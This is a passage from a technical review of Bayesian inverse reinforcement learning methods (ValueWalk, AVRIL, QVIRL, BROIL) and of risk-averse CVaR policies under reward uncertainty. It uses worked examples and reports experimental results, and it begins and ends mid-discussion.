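The speed comes from treating most of the network as known. The posterior captures uncertainty about how to weight the 64 features but not about whether they are the right features, even though the network learned them from twelve demonstrations.

Rankings and demonstrations also carry different information. On 100 random 6×6 gridworlds, Brown and colleagues compared Bayesian REX on ranked random trajectories with Bayesian IRL on the same number of optimal demonstrations, and planned for the mean reward in both cases. With two trajectories each, which gave Bayesian REX only one comparison, the average policy loss was 1.78 for Bayesian REX and 0.04 for Bayesian IRL. With ten or more, the two methods performed about equally well. The rankings came from the true reward and contained no mistakes, and a human judge would be unlikely to rank as accurately.

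### Sampling action values

Bajgar, Abate and colleagues (2024), in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, keep ordinary demonstrations and reverse the direction of the calculation. Finding the optimal action values for a given reward function requires planning. Finding the reward function for given optimal action values requires one subtraction per action:

R(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) max_b Q*(s′, b).

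For the delivery robot, suppose the proposed value of stepping onto rubber is −5. The remaining step to the dock is worth −1, so the reward for rubber is m = −5 + 0.9 = −4.1.

The ValueWalk sampler proposes a set of action values and uses them directly to compute the likelihood. It then converts them to rewards to evaluate the prior, with a correction factor for the change of variables. A smooth approximation to the maximum makes the calculation differentiable, so ValueWalk can use Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which follows the gradient to propose long jumps that still have a good chance of being accepted.

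On a 3×3 grid, PolicyWalk and ValueWalk gave statistically indistinguishable posteriors, as they should, but PolicyWalk was much slower on larger grids. Successive samples in a walk resemble each other, so the researchers measured the time per effective sample, the equivalent of one independent draw. With 9 states, PolicyWalk took 0.86 seconds and ValueWalk 0.20. With 144 states, the times were 246 and 0.77 seconds, so 2,000 effective samples would take PolicyWalk nearly six days and ValueWalk 26 minutes. On three simulated control tasks with continuous states, where ValueWalk samples the parameters of an approximate value function, a run took between 2 and 19 hours.

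### Fitting a distribution instead of sampling

Variational inference replaces the walk with an optimisation. One chooses a convenient family of distributions q, often normal, and adjusts q until it is as close as possible to the posterior. Approximate Variational Reward Imitation Learning (AVRIL), the method of Chan and van der Schaar, trains two networks together. One outputs a mean and a variance for the reward at each point, and the other outputs action values Q_θ. The objective, which training maximises over the demonstrated transitions, has three terms:

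log P(a | s, Q_θ) − KL(q ‖ prior) + c · log q(Q_θ(s, a) − γ Q_θ(s′, a′)).

The first term fits Q_θ to the demonstrator's actions. The second keeps q near the prior, where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of mismatch between two distributions. The third penalizes Q_θ when the rewards it implies are improbable under q, and c sets the strength of this penalty. AVRIL has no inner planning problem to solve, and it took 1 to 5 minutes on the control tasks that took ValueWalk hours.

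This approach can get the tail wrong in two ways. First, variational methods usually minimise KL(q ‖ posterior), which penalises q heavily for putting probability where the posterior has almost none, but only lightly for leaving out a region that holds a few percent, so q tends to be too narrow. Second, a normal distribution has no skew, so it can understate a long lower tail even when its mean and variance are exactly right. For example, the grass bonus has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of about 118. A normal distribution with those values has a CVaR of −239 at α = 0.95, but the correct value is −500.

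AVRIL has a further problem because Q_θ is a single estimate. Chan and van der Schaar acknowledge that one set of action values cannot reflect a whole distribution of rewards. The third term ties q to that estimate, so q omits the uncertainty about the values. On the 3×3 grid, the ValueWalk researchers found some of AVRIL's reward distributions much too narrow. AVRIL also gave a hazard that the demonstrator had avoided a reward no lower than that of most other states, because the original AVRIL uses no model of the environment and learns only about visited states.

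*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) reports that the posterior depends heavily on c. On another 3×3 grid, c = 0.1 essentially returned the prior, while c = 0.5 shrank the standard deviation below 0.001 in eight of nine states. The paper used c = 0.2, which still gave five states standard deviations below 0.2, compared with 40 to 64 in the sampled posterior. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also found AVRIL's uncertainty estimates unreliable. These criticisms come from overlapping groups of authors with competing methods, but a more than 200-fold error in the standard deviation is hard to dispute in that example.

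QVIRL, a variational method, places a distribution over the optimal action values. A network outputs a mean, a standard deviation and an embedding for each state-action pair, and the similarity of two embeddings determines how strongly the corresponding values correlate. These correlations matter because adding the same constant to every action value in a state doesn't change the demonstrator's choice, so the data leave those values with shared uncertainty.

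QVIRL obtains rewards by the same subtraction as ValueWalk. The maximum of several normal variables is not normal, so QVIRL takes the maximum two actions at a time and replaces each result with a normal distribution of the same mean and variance. It also approximates the softmax averaged over uncertain action values. Training took about 90 minutes to 7 hours on a GPU for Atari games, and 2 to 15 minutes on one processor core for everything else. The rewards are normal by construction, so the grass problem remains, although the paper mentions transformations that could add skew.

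### How accurate the approximations are

The QVIRL paper tested both variational methods on 100 random 8×8 gridworlds, using 5,000 ValueWalk samples per gridworld as the reference. Each state's reward was drawn from a normal distribution with mean −1. A demonstrator with β = 2 gave five demonstrations of length five, which covered at most 25 of the 64 states. The learners were given the transition probabilities, β and the distribution from which the rewards were drawn. AVRIL was adapted to use the known dynamics, and c was tuned on ten further gridworlds to match the ValueWalk posterior as closely as possible.

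The posterior's 90% interval for a state's reward contained the true reward in a proportion 0.89 of states for ValueWalk and 0.90 for QVIRL, with standard errors of 0.004, and 0.52 for AVRIL, with a standard error of 0.006. AVRIL's intervals were too short, and they were also wrongly centred because its means lay too close to the prior's. If length were the only error, 52% coverage would imply standard deviations about 43% of the correct size.

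ValueWalk's figure, 0.888 before rounding, is three standard errors below 0.90. This may be because the gridworlds end an episode in the states with the highest rewards, while the prior treats every reward as independent of whether the episode ends there.

This is a good result for QVIRL, but coverage is measured one state at a time, and a policy's return adds up rewards from many states. Suppose a policy visits ten states once each, without discounting, and each reward has a standard deviation of 3. The return has a standard deviation of about 9.5 if the rewards are independent and 30 if they are perfectly correlated, but the intervals for the individual states are the same in both cases. A 90% interval also doesn't describe the shape of the distribution beyond its endpoints, and CVaR depends on that shape because it averages over the tail.

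### What caution gained from each posterior

The same study therefore computed two policies from each posterior, one maximising the mean return and the other maximising the CVaR over the worst 10% (α = 0.90). The table gives the results with standard errors, on a scale where 0 is the return of a random policy and 100 is the return of the optimal policy, both under the true reward. The last two columns use ValueWalk's posterior for every policy, including those computed from the QVIRL and AVRIL posteriors. Scores in those columns can exceed 100 because some hypotheses offer more reward than the true one.

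| Policy | Return under the true reward | Posterior mean | Posterior CVaR, α = 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ValueWalk, mean | 75.4 ± 1.8 | 112.1 ± 2.8 | 59.9 ± 2.8 |
| ValueWalk, CVaR | 75.8 ± 1.3 | 107.7 ± 3.0 | 62.1 ± 2.3 |
| QVIRL, mean | 70.8 ± 2.1 | 106.4 ± 3.2 | 49.0 ± 3.9 |
| QVIRL, CVaR | 66.9 ± 1.9 | 89.6 ± 3.3 | 49.7 ± 2.8 |
| AVRIL, mean | −22.2 ± 4.8 | 5.4 ± 2.7 | −86.3 ± 3.4 |
| AVRIL, CVaR | 36.7 ± 1.1 | 27.1 ± 1.4 | 14.0 ± 1.3 |
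| Optimal for the true reward | 100 | 64.0 ± 3.4 | −4.1 ± 4.5 |
| Random | 0 | 5.4 ± 1.4 | −17.1 ± 1.3 |

With ValueWalk, the cautious policy's CVaR was 2.2 higher and its mean 4.4 lower. If the two policies' results were independent, the standard errors of these differences would be about 3.6 and 4.1, so neither difference would be distinguishable from noise. Both policies ran in the same 100 gridworlds, so a paired comparison would probably be more precise, but the paper doesn't report one. As expected, each policy did better on the quantity it was built to maximise. Taking the figures at face value, only a user with a mean weight λ below one third would prefer the cautious policy. The true return was practically the same for both.

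With QVIRL, the cautious policy raised the CVaR by only 0.7 and lowered the mean by 16.8, a drop of more than three and a half standard errors even without pairing. A user would need λ below about 0.04 to prefer it. Caution had no detectable benefit because the policy guarded against QVIRL's estimate of the bad tail, which differs from ValueWalk's even though QVIRL's intervals for single states are well calibrated. Even ValueWalk's risk-neutral policy has a better CVaR than QVIRL's cautious one, 59.9 against 49.7. Bajgar and colleagues likewise conclude that QVIRL captures the tail less faithfully than the mean.

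AVRIL shows the opposite pattern. Its risk-neutral policy did worse than random under the true reward, and caution raised the true return from −22.2 to 36.7. The posterior mean also rose, from 5.4 to 27.1, although the paper's text describes a fall in mean return for all methods. The risk-neutral policy maximises the mean, and its mean in this table is low only because AVRIL's mean reward is badly wrong. Caution presumably helped by limiting how far the policy could exploit those errors. But replacing AVRIL with ValueWalk and staying risk-neutral would give a true return of 75.4, about twice what caution achieved with AVRIL.

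The optimal policy for the true reward has a CVaR of −4.1, far below that of either ValueWalk policy. It crosses states that no demonstration visited, where the posterior still allows very negative rewards, so a cautious agent that knows only the demonstrations would reject it.

These results are for a learner with the right β and prior, on small grids and at one confidence level. One should expect the same methods to do no better when those assumptions fail.

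### How many samples make a tail

Even an exact sampler puts few samples in the tail, 20 out of 2,000 at α = 0.99. If returns are normally distributed with unit standard deviation, 2,000 independent samples give the mean with a standard error of 0.022. The standard error of the CVaR is 0.055 at α = 0.95 and 0.10 at α = 0.99, and a skewed tail makes it larger.

The samples are rarely independent, so researchers discard many of them. In the Atari experiments with Bayesian REX, Brown and colleagues ran 200,000 steps, dropped the first 5,000 and kept every twentieth, which leaves 9,750 samples and about 490 in the worst 5%. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* drew 200 to 1,000 samples, depending on the environment, and used every other one. *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) generally thinned 200 samples to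 50. These two papers used the samples to choose queries. For a cautious policy at α = 0.95, a set of 50 samples would have an average of 2.5 in the tail, and 8% of the time it would not include the −500 grass hypothesis. An ensemble of five networks, a common substitute for a posterior, is too small to represent a 5% tail because each network makes up 20% of the ensemble.

Small samples also make the estimated CVaR too high on average, because the formula of Rockafellar and Uryasev takes a maximum over σ, and on a finite sample that maximum fits chance features of the draw. Choosing the policy with the best estimate adds a second upward bias, since a policy may score best partly because the sampler missed the hypotheses under which it does badly. Scoring the chosen policy on fresh samples removes the second bias and shows how large it was.

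Brown and Niekum allow for sampling error when they estimate a quantile of policy loss. They sort the losses and take one further into the tail than the sample quantile. With 2,000 independent samples and α = 0.95, their formula takes the 1,916th smallest loss for 95% confidence, while the plain estimate would be the 1,900th. At α = 0.99, even the largest loss gives 95% confidence only with at least 299 samples.

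None of these corrections helps if the walk never reached part of the posterior. Ramachandran and Amir note that posteriors in IRL typically have several separate peaks. A walk that takes small steps can stay on one peak for the whole run, and its samples will still appear to have converged. The usual check is to run several walks from distant starting points, but this can only find peaks that at least one walk reaches.

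### When the model of the demonstrator is wrong

The likelihood rests on an assumption about how people choose, and if that assumption is wrong, the posterior can give almost no probability to the harmful rewards that belong in its tail. Suppose the delivery robot's trainer gives one demonstration in the second wing and drives across the rubber. Suppose also that the prior probability that rubber is harmful is 10% and that the two routes are the only options. If rubber is harmful, crossing it is a mistake that lowers the return by 7.5. A demonstrator with β = 0.1 makes such a mistake 32% of the time, and one with β = 1 only 0.06% of the time. After the demonstration, the probability of harm is 6.2% if the learner assumes β = 0.1, 0.008% if it assumes β = 1 and less than one in 10^33 if it assumes β = 10. A fully cautious robot at α = 0.95 takes the detour when the probability of harm is above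 about 0.9%, so of these three assumptions, only β = 0.1 leads it to take the detour.

Inferred rewards are most sensitive where the demonstrator hardly ever errs. The softmax model implies that the gap in value between two actions is

Q*(s, a) − Q*(s, b) = (1/β) · log(P(a | s) / P(b | s)).

With β = 1, a demonstrator who picks the worse action once in 1,000 times implies a reward gap of 6.9, and one who picks it once in 10,000 times implies a gap of 9.2. The two demonstrators behave almost identically, yet the second gap is a third larger. As the error rate approaches zero, an arbitrarily small mistake about behaviour can produce an arbitrarily large mistake about reward. The actions people almost never take are often the disastrous ones, whose rewards determine the tail.

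The QVIRL paper tested wrong values of β. The experiments used simulated demonstrators at four levels of reliability, from random to optimal, and trained QVIRL on each one's demonstrations, assuming each of the four levels in turn. With few demonstrations, QVIRL did best when it assumed a less reliable demonstrator than the real one. Assuming the correct β mattered more with more demonstrations, but a slight underestimate still did less harm than an overestimate. The score was the probability that QVIRL assigned to the demonstrator's best action, so the experiments do not measure the tail. But the rubber example also suggests that underestimating β is safer, because a high β erases unfavourable hypotheses that a low β preserves.

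In a harsher gridworld test, Brown and colleagues gave Bayesian IRL random trajectories while it assumed an almost faultless demonstrator (β = 50). The average policy loss was 3.5 with two trajectories and still 3.2 with thirty. With optimal demonstrations, the loss fell from 0.04 to 0.006. Bayesian REX, which received the random trajectories and their ranking, also reached 0.006.

Extra data did not help because no reward function under the assumed model could explain that behaviour. When this happens, the posterior concentrates on the reward functions whose predicted action probabilities are closest to the real ones in KL divergence. It narrows as data accumulate, whether or not those functions are near the truth, so the tail shrinks even when it should stay wide.

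Systematic biases have the same effect. The softmax model allows for slips that are independent and rarer the more reward they lose. People also act on false beliefs, give in to temptation and fail to look ahead. A trainer who does not know that rubber ruins the wheels will cross it every time. At β = 1, three crossings lower the posterior probability that rubber is harmful from 10% to about 4 in 100 billion, and each further crossing lowers it again.

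Several remedies replace or loosen the model of the demonstrator. Bajgar and colleagues list models in which people act rationally except for occasional lapses, and models of specific kinds of irrationality. They note that one can also infer the model itself. The QVIRL paper proposes estimating β along with the action values.

A little doubt about the trainer changes the rubber example. Suppose the learner gives 95% probability to a trainer with β = 10 and 5% to one who chooses at random. After one crossing, the probability of harm is 0.28%. At α = 0.99 an adversary may multiply that by 100, to 28%, and the robot takes the detour. After three crossings, the probability of harm falls to 0.07%, and the robot takes the shortcut.

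Doubt of this kind makes the learner slower to draw conclusions from good demonstrations. If a crossing can mean either that rubber is safe or that the trainer did not know better, the learner may never be able to tell which from demonstrations alone. It needs another kind of evidence, such as a ranking or a direct answer. The doubt also helps only with biases that someone thought to include in the model.

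### What the prior and the features leave out

Where the demonstrations carry no information about a reward, its posterior is the same as its prior, so the shape of the prior determines how bad the tail is. Ramachandran and Amir suggest a uniform prior when nothing is known, a normal or Laplace prior when most states have negligible rewards, and a prior with peaks at both extremes for tasks with a few goal states. If the prior on the unknown rubber reward m has a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 3, the CVaR of m at α = 0.99 is −6.1 under a uniform prior, −9.0 under a normal one and −11.4 under a Laplace one. A risk-neutral robot acts identically under all three. A cautious robot can act differently, and demonstrations on tile provide no evidence about which prior is right.

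A prior can also carry information from one state to another. For adventure games, Ramachandran and Amir used a prior that makes neighbouring states likely to have related rewards. This reduces the number of states about which the learner knows nothing, but a mistaken link can mislead it. For example, if the prior assumes that all floors have similar rewards, safe demonstrations on tile count as evidence that rubber is safe.

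In the extreme case, the prior gives a reward function zero probability. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood, so the function's posterior probability is also zero whatever the demonstrator does. The adversary in the dual form of CVaR can only multiply existing probabilities, so it cannot give that function any weight. The soft-robust objective, quantiles, the entropic measure and a maxmin criterion over posterior samples also depend only on reward functions with positive posterior probability. Changing α or λ therefore cannot protect against a reward function that the prior excludes.

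A missing feature excludes rewards in this way. Suppose the robot's sensor reports only "floor" and doesn't distinguish rubber from tile. Every reward function the robot can represent then gives rubber the same reward as tile. If that reward is known to be −1, the shortcut's return is −1.9 under every hypothesis, and its CVaR is −1.9 at every α. The posterior has no uncertainty about the reward for rubber, even though the robot has never crossed it, and drawing more samples would not change the CVaR.

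It can be hard to tell a missing feature from a badly weighted one. In the Atari game Seaquest, Brown and colleagues found that the 5% quantile under Bayesian REX strongly favoured a policy that did nothing and scored zero. Adding one ranked demonstration of idleness corrected this. The features had not changed, so they must already have been able to express that idleness is bad, and the posterior had given rewards that penalise it too little weight. Brown and colleagues state that their bounds hold only if the features are good, the sampler converges quickly and the preferences are accurate, and they leave detecting missing features to future work.

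A designer can prepare for part of this by giving unfamiliar states their own feature with a wide prior, as the unknown m does for rubber in the delivery robot example. The robot can then be cautious about a floor it has never seen, provided its sensors can tell that the floor is new. It will also avoid harmless new things until someone tells it they are harmless.

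## Computing the policy by linear programming when the environment is known

A sampled posterior is a list of N reward functions R_1, …, R_N with probabilities p_1, …, p_N, usually 1/N each. Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning (BROIL), a method by Brown and colleagues, finds the policy that maximises the soft-robust objective over this list. When there are finitely many states and actions and the transition probabilities are known, the problem reduces to a single linear programme, which maximises a weighted sum of variables subject to linear equations and inequalities. Standard software solves such programmes in polynomial time.

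### From action probabilities to occupancies

Return is not linear in the policy's action probabilities, which would otherwise be the natural variables for the linear program. To reach a state two decisions away, the agent has to pick the right action twice, so the probability of reaching it contains a product of two action probabilities. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, gives a five-state example where such products appear in the return, and notes that return need not be concave in the policy.

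BROIL instead uses the discounted occupancy of each state-action pair:

u(s, a) = Σ_t γ^t P(s_t = s, a_t = a).

For the delivery robot's shortcut, the step onto rubber has an occupancy of 1 and the step after it has an occupancy of 0.9. The return under hypothesis i is the sum of rewards weighted by occupancies,

ρ_i(u) = Σ_{s,a} R_i(s, a) u(s, a),

which gives m − 0.9 for the shortcut, as before. This is linear in u.

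Not every list of non-negative numbers is a possible set of occupancies, because an agent can only leave a state that it has entered. If p_0(s′) is the probability of starting in s′, the occupancies have to satisfy a flow constraint for every state s′:

Σ_a u(s′, a) = p_0(s′) + γ Σ_{s,a} P(s′ | s, a) u(s, a).

The left side is the discounted time spent in s′, and the right side adds the starts in s′ to the discounted arrivals there. Grand-Clément shows that these equations, together with u ≥ 0, describe the occupancies of all policies, including those that depend on all past states and actions. Each solution is also the occupancy of a policy that depends only on the current state, so using the history brings no advantage here.

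### The full programme

The formula of Rockafellar and Uryasev gives CVaR as a maximum over a threshold σ, but it contains the shortfall (σ − ρ_i)₊, which is not linear. BROIL replaces each shortfall with a variable z_i that must be at least 0 and at least σ − ρ_i. Raising z_i lowers the objective, so the solver makes it as small as the two conditions allow, and that smallest value is the shortfall. The maximisation over σ then merges with the maximisation over u:

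maximise λ Σ_i p_i ρ_i(u) + (1 − λ) [σ − Σ_i p_i z_i / (1 − α)]

over u, σ and z, subject to

- z_i ≥ σ − ρ_i(u) for every hypothesis i;
- Σ_a u(s′, a) − γ Σ_{s,a} P(s′ | s, a) u(s, a) = p_0(s′) for every state s′;
- u(s, a) ≥ 0 for every state and action, and z_i ≥ 0 for every hypothesis.

With S states and A actions, the linear programme has SA + N + 1 variables: SA occupancies, N shortfalls and one threshold. Its constraints are S flow equations, N shortfall inequalities, and the requirement that the SA occupancies and N shortfalls be non-negative. The programme's size grows linearly with N, the number of hypotheses.

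The standard form in *Supplementary Materials for Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Brown, Niekum and Petrik, 2020) has a plus sign on the shortfall term, which anyone implementing the method should check. The plus sign must be a misprint, because it would let the solver raise the objective without limit by increasing z.

When λ is 0 and α is high enough for CVaR to equal the worst return, BROIL solves the same problem as Grand-Clément's maxmin programme for a finite set of reward functions. That programme maximises a number t, subject to t ≤ ρ_i(u) for every i.

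Optimising baseline regret means subtracting the demonstrator's return under hypothesis i from ρ_i wherever it appears. In practice the demonstrator's full policy is unknown, so Brown and colleagues estimate this return by averaging the discounted feature counts of the demonstrated trajectories and multiplying them by each hypothesis's reward weights. If the policy and the demonstrations start from different distributions of states, part of the measured regret reflects that difference, and potential shaping no longer cancels.

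Once the solver has found the best occupancies, dividing each by the total for its state gives the policy:

π(a | s) = u(s, a) / Σ_b u(s, b).

If the policy never visits a state, both numbers are 0 and the choice of action there does not affect the programme's objective. An agent later placed in such a state therefore has no protection. Giving every state where the agent might start a positive probability in p_0 fixes this.

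Even in states the agent visits, the best action can depend on where the agent was likely to start. This dependence is never necessary when the reward is known. Grand-Clément gives a two-state example in which the agent makes one decision. In the second state, it can take a safe reward of 0 or a gamble with a reward between −1 and 1. The gamble's reward is high when the reward available in the first state is low. Under the worst-case criterion, an agent that always starts in the second state should never gamble, but one equally likely to start in either state should gamble with probability 1/2, because the gamble offsets low rewards in the first state.

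### Why the best policy may toss a coin

In an example with one decision, two hypotheses are equally likely. Action A returns 4 under the first and −4 under the second, and action B returns −2 under the first and 2 under the second. Let λ = 0 and α = 0.5, so the tail is the worse of the two hypotheses.

The single flow equation is u_A + u_B = 1, so the occupancies are simply the probabilities of the two actions. The programme maximises σ − z_1 − z_2, subject to

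z_1 ≥ σ − (4u_A − 2u_B) and z_2 ≥ σ − (−4u_A + 2u_B).

Always choosing A gives a CVaR of −4, and always choosing B gives −2. If the agent chooses A with probability x, its expected return is 6x − 2 under the first hypothesis and 2 − 6x under the second. The CVaR is the smaller of these, −|6x − 2|, which reaches its maximum of 0 at x = 1/3. Both expected returns are then 0, and so are σ, z_1 and z_2.

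No policy does better than x = 1/3. Adding the two inequalities gives z_1 + z_2 ≥ 2σ, so the objective is at most −σ when σ is positive. When σ is negative, the objective is at most σ because the shortfalls cannot be negative. The mean return is 0 for every x, so x = 1/3 is also the best choice for any λ below 1, and all policies tie at λ = 1.

With a known reward function, the agent would never need to randomise. The objective is then linear in the occupancies, so it reaches its maximum at a corner of the feasible region, and each corner corresponds to a deterministic policy. CVaR is concave but has kinks where the set of hypotheses in the tail changes. Its maximum can lie at a kink between two corners, so the agent may need to randomise. In the example, the kink is at x = 1/3, where the worse of the two hypotheses changes.

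The amount of mixing is limited, because the programme always has an optimal solution with at most S + T − 1 positive occupancies, where T is the number of hypotheses whose return equals σ exactly. In the example S is 1 and T is 2, so both actions can have positive occupancy. In a larger problem where only a few hypotheses have a return of exactly σ, the policy can be deterministic in most states.

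### What the coin protects

The CVaR of 0 is calculated from expected returns, and no single decision in the example returns 0. An agent that chooses A one third of the time gets −4 with probability 1/6, −2 with probability 1/3, 2 with probability 1/3 and 4 with probability 1/6. The worst half of these outcomes averages −8/3, or about −2.7, compared with −2 under B. Someone who will make the decision once and cares about the outcome should choose B.

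This holds in general. Delage, Kuhn and Wiesemann (2016), in *“Dice”-sion making under uncertainty*, prove that when CVaR is applied to realised outcomes with a known distribution, a random choice between actions never beats the best of those actions. They also prove that randomising can help when the distribution is uncertain and the decision maker plans for the worst one. They illustrate this with an urn containing an unknown mix of red and blue balls. A player names a colour and draws a ball, losing a dollar if the colours match and winning one if they differ. Naming either colour has a worst-case expected reward of −1 dollar, because all the balls might be that colour, but choosing the colour by a fair coin toss raises it to 0.

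BROIL's use of randomness resembles the urn. In the dual form of CVaR, the adversary reweights the hypotheses after seeing the policy's action probabilities but before the coin lands, so randomizing hedges expected return across hypotheses. The agent must also commit to the coin's result, because if it recalculates after the coin has selected A, it finds a CVaR of −4 and would rather switch to B.

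The hedge is useful in practice when the same unknown reward applies to many decisions. Over 100 independent decisions in the example, the average outcome has a standard deviation of about 0.28 under either hypothesis, and the CVaR of that average is about −0.2. Choosing B every time still gives a CVaR of −2. Choosing A every third time on a fixed schedule would do slightly better than randomizing, because it removes the chance variation in how often A is chosen.

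A random policy can also be awkward to use. Grand-Clément mentions medicine, where clinicians may find it hard to explain why a random number generator picked part of the treatment. Requiring a deterministic policy would avoid this, but the programme would then need integer variables and be much harder to solve.

### When to replace a machine's parts

Brown and colleagues first tested BROIL without demonstrations, using a prior over rewards in place of a posterior. In the test problem, a factory has many machines that age through four states. In each state, the factory can replace a machine's parts, which is expensive, or do nothing and risk damage at an unknown cost. The cost of doing nothing has a gamma distribution with a low mean and a tail that lengthens as the machine ages, and the cost of replacement has a normal distribution. The discount factor is 0.95, and a machine is equally likely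 to start in any state.

The researchers drew 2,000 reward functions from the prior and maximised the soft-robust objective over returns with α = 0.99. With two actions per state, the programme has 2,009 variables, 4 flow equations and 2,000 shortfall inequalities.

At λ = 1 the policy never replaces a part, since doing nothing has a higher expected reward at every age. As λ falls, the policy starts replacing parts some of the time. At λ = 0 it replaces parts with some probability in the second and third states and always replaces them in the fourth, where the tail of possible damage is longest. Brown and colleagues report that a small reduction in mean return gave a large improvement in CVaR, and that every policy with λ below 1 had a much shorter lower tail than the risk-neutral policy.

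Randomising makes sense here because the factory can implement a replacement probability by replacing that fraction of its machines. The sample is the weak point, because the exact probabilities depend on which extreme costs happened to be drawn among the 20 reward functions in the tail.

*Risk-Averse MDPs under Reward Ambiguity* (Ruan, Chen and Ho, 2023) later compared BROIL with several alternatives using smaller training sets of 100 to 500 samples, with 100 repetitions at each size. The tests used randomly generated MDPs and a version of the machine problem. The paper's own model maximises a weighted average of the mean and a lower quantile, evaluating both under the least favourable distribution within a set distance of the sampled one. For the mean, this amounts to subtracting a penalty proportional to the length of the occupancy vector, which discourages policies that depend on a few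 state-action pairs.

Ruan and colleagues' model performed best on the mean and on the quantiles at α = 0.85, 0.90 and 0.95, and they highlight that its quantiles were higher than BROIL's in the random MDPs. They credit both the protection against a wrong distribution and the use of the quantile as the risk measure. The choice of risk measure favours their model in this comparison, because BROIL maximises CVaR and they did not score the policies by CVaR. The results still suggest that with a few hundred samples, treating the sampled distribution as exact makes the policy worse.

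### One ambiguous demonstration

The second BROIL experiment used a gridworld with white cells, red cells and an exit in the bottom right corner. The agent moves deterministically in four directions, and γ is 0.95. A single demonstration shows some preference for white over red and for leaving the grid, but it doesn't show what to do from the top right, where the shortest way out crosses red cells. Brown and colleagues drew 2,000 samples from the posterior with Bayesian IRL and set α to 0.95.

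The policy for the mean reward (λ = 1) takes the shortcut through the red cells. With λ = 0, the version based on returns still crosses one red cell, and the version based on baseline regret crosses none. As λ rises, the regret version shifts toward the shortcut.

A simplified case shows why the two cautious policies differ. Suppose the agent can leave by a route of five white cells or a shortcut of two white cells and one red cell, and the demonstrator crossed five white cells. We ignore discounting and consider two hypotheses whose weight vectors have roughly unit length.

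| | White −0.70, red −0.71 | White −0.10, red −0.99 | Worse of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return, white route | −3.50 | −0.50 | −3.50 |
| Return, shortcut | −2.11 | −1.19 | −2.11 |
| Baseline regret, white route | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Baseline regret, shortcut | 1.39 | −0.69 | −0.69 |

The first hypothesis, where every step has a large negative reward, gives the lowest returns, so optimising the worst-case return favours the shortcut. The demonstrator also did badly under that hypothesis, so it is not a bad case for the white route when measured by baseline regret. The hypothesis where red is much worse than white matters for regret, because the demonstrator avoided red.

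The rationality parameter β affects the policy through the same tail. Brown and colleagues used β = 10, and their cautious return-based policy differed from the demonstration in one state. With unit-length weights, two actions can easily differ in value by only 0.1, in which case a demonstrator with β = 10 picks the worse one 27% of the time. Some hypotheses under which a demonstrated action was a mistake therefore remain in the posterior, but they would almost disappear at β = 100. Brown and colleagues report that a large β makes the policy match every demonstrated action, although they say that a range of β values gave very similar results overall.

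### The comparison with other methods

Brown and colleagues compared BROIL's policies with those of two earlier methods. Maximum-entropy IRL looks for a policy that matches the demonstrations' feature counts and is otherwise as random as possible. In the gridworld, its policy sometimes cut through red cells and sometimes moved away from the exit. The policy from Linear Programming Apprenticeship Learning (LPAL), a successor to Syed and Schapire's maxmin method, avoided red cells but made many random moves and did not always reach the exit quickly.

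LPAL wanders partly because of how Brown and colleagues adapted it. The original assumes that the designer knows which features are good or bad. They dropped this assumption and let the adversary choose weights of either sign, as in the loose bound that Brown and Niekum criticised. The worst-case regret is then minus the largest difference in feature counts. Its highest possible value is 0, which the agent reaches by copying the counts exactly. Crossing fewer white cells than the demonstrator is as bad as crossing more, so the agent has a reason to use up steps. Unlike the original, this version cannot reward the agent for outperforming the demonstrator.

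Both versions of BROIL had better distributions of outcomes than the two earlier methods, and the regret version beat them on mean and CVaR. However, the researchers scored all the policies under the posterior that BROIL had optimised. For each λ, BROIL finds the policy with the highest soft-robust objective under that posterior, so neither earlier method could have scored higher on that objective. The size of the gap and the behaviour of the policies are still informative.

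Brown and colleagues chose this test to avoid assuming one true reward function. It doesn't show how the policies perform under a true reward, or what happens if the features omit something or the demonstrator makes mistakes that the softmax model doesn't describe. The QVIRL experiments scored policies under a true reward, and with the most accurate posterior the cautious and risk-neutral policies achieved practically the same return.

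### Run times and limits

Solving the programme is fast for problems of moderate size. In Brown and colleagues' tests, a 60-by-60 grid with 3,600 states took an average of 119 seconds on a laptop with SciPy's standard solver. They also tested the machine problem with 200 hypotheses and up to 5,000 states, and with 100 states and up to 5,000 hypotheses. These runs took at most a few hundred seconds. Brown and colleagues have published code for the timing tests and both experiments.

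They compare the 119 seconds with the two hours an earlier CVaR method took on a grid of similar size. That method solves a different problem, in which the reward is known and the risk comes from chance outcomes, so the comparison is weak evidence of which algorithm is more efficient. The 119 seconds also exclude the time to sample the posterior, which can be far longer with PolicyWalk, even on a small grid.

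Memory can become a constraint before computing time does. With four actions, 3,600 states and 2,000 hypotheses, the table of rewards has 28.8 million entries. If the rewards are weighted sums of k features, one can add the policy's k feature counts as variables and use them to write each shortfall inequality. With the gridworld's two colours as features, the 2,000 hypotheses can be stored as only 4,000 weights.

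The programme also assumes that the agent learns nothing more about the reward while it acts. Grand-Clément describes an agent that repeatedly chooses between two actions. One action always gives a reward of 1 and the other 0, but the agent doesn't know which is which. Choosing at random every time gives an expected return of 5 when γ is 0.9. If the agent can see its first reward, it can choose the better action from then on, which raises the expected return to 9.5. In imitation learning the agent usually can't see the reward, but a robot that could notice damage to its wheels would benefit from a policy that reacts to the damage.

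A more basic limit is that the flow constraints require correct transition probabilities. If these are wrong, the solver optimises over occupancies that no policy can produce in the real environment, and neither α nor λ protects against that error. Allowing for uncertain transitions makes the problem much harder. Grand-Clément proves that with both rewards and transitions uncertain, even finding the worst-case return of one fixed policy is NP-hard in general.

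The linear programme needs a variable for every state-action pair, so it cannot handle continuous states directly. Dividing the state space into cells works only in low dimensions, since ten positions for each of a robot arm's seven joints produce ten million states. Javed and colleagues developed a policy-gradient version for continuous problems and for environments with unknown dynamics.

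## Training the policy by gradient when the environment is unknown

PG-BROIL, the policy-gradient method of Javed and colleagues, keeps BROIL's objective and finite list of reward hypotheses but represents the policy as a neural network with parameters θ. It runs the current policy, uses those runs to estimate how a small change in θ would change the objective, and moves θ in the direction that increases the objective.

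### The gradient of the soft-robust objective

Write ρ_i(θ) for the policy's return under hypothesis R_i. Standard policy gradient methods estimate its gradient from trial runs:

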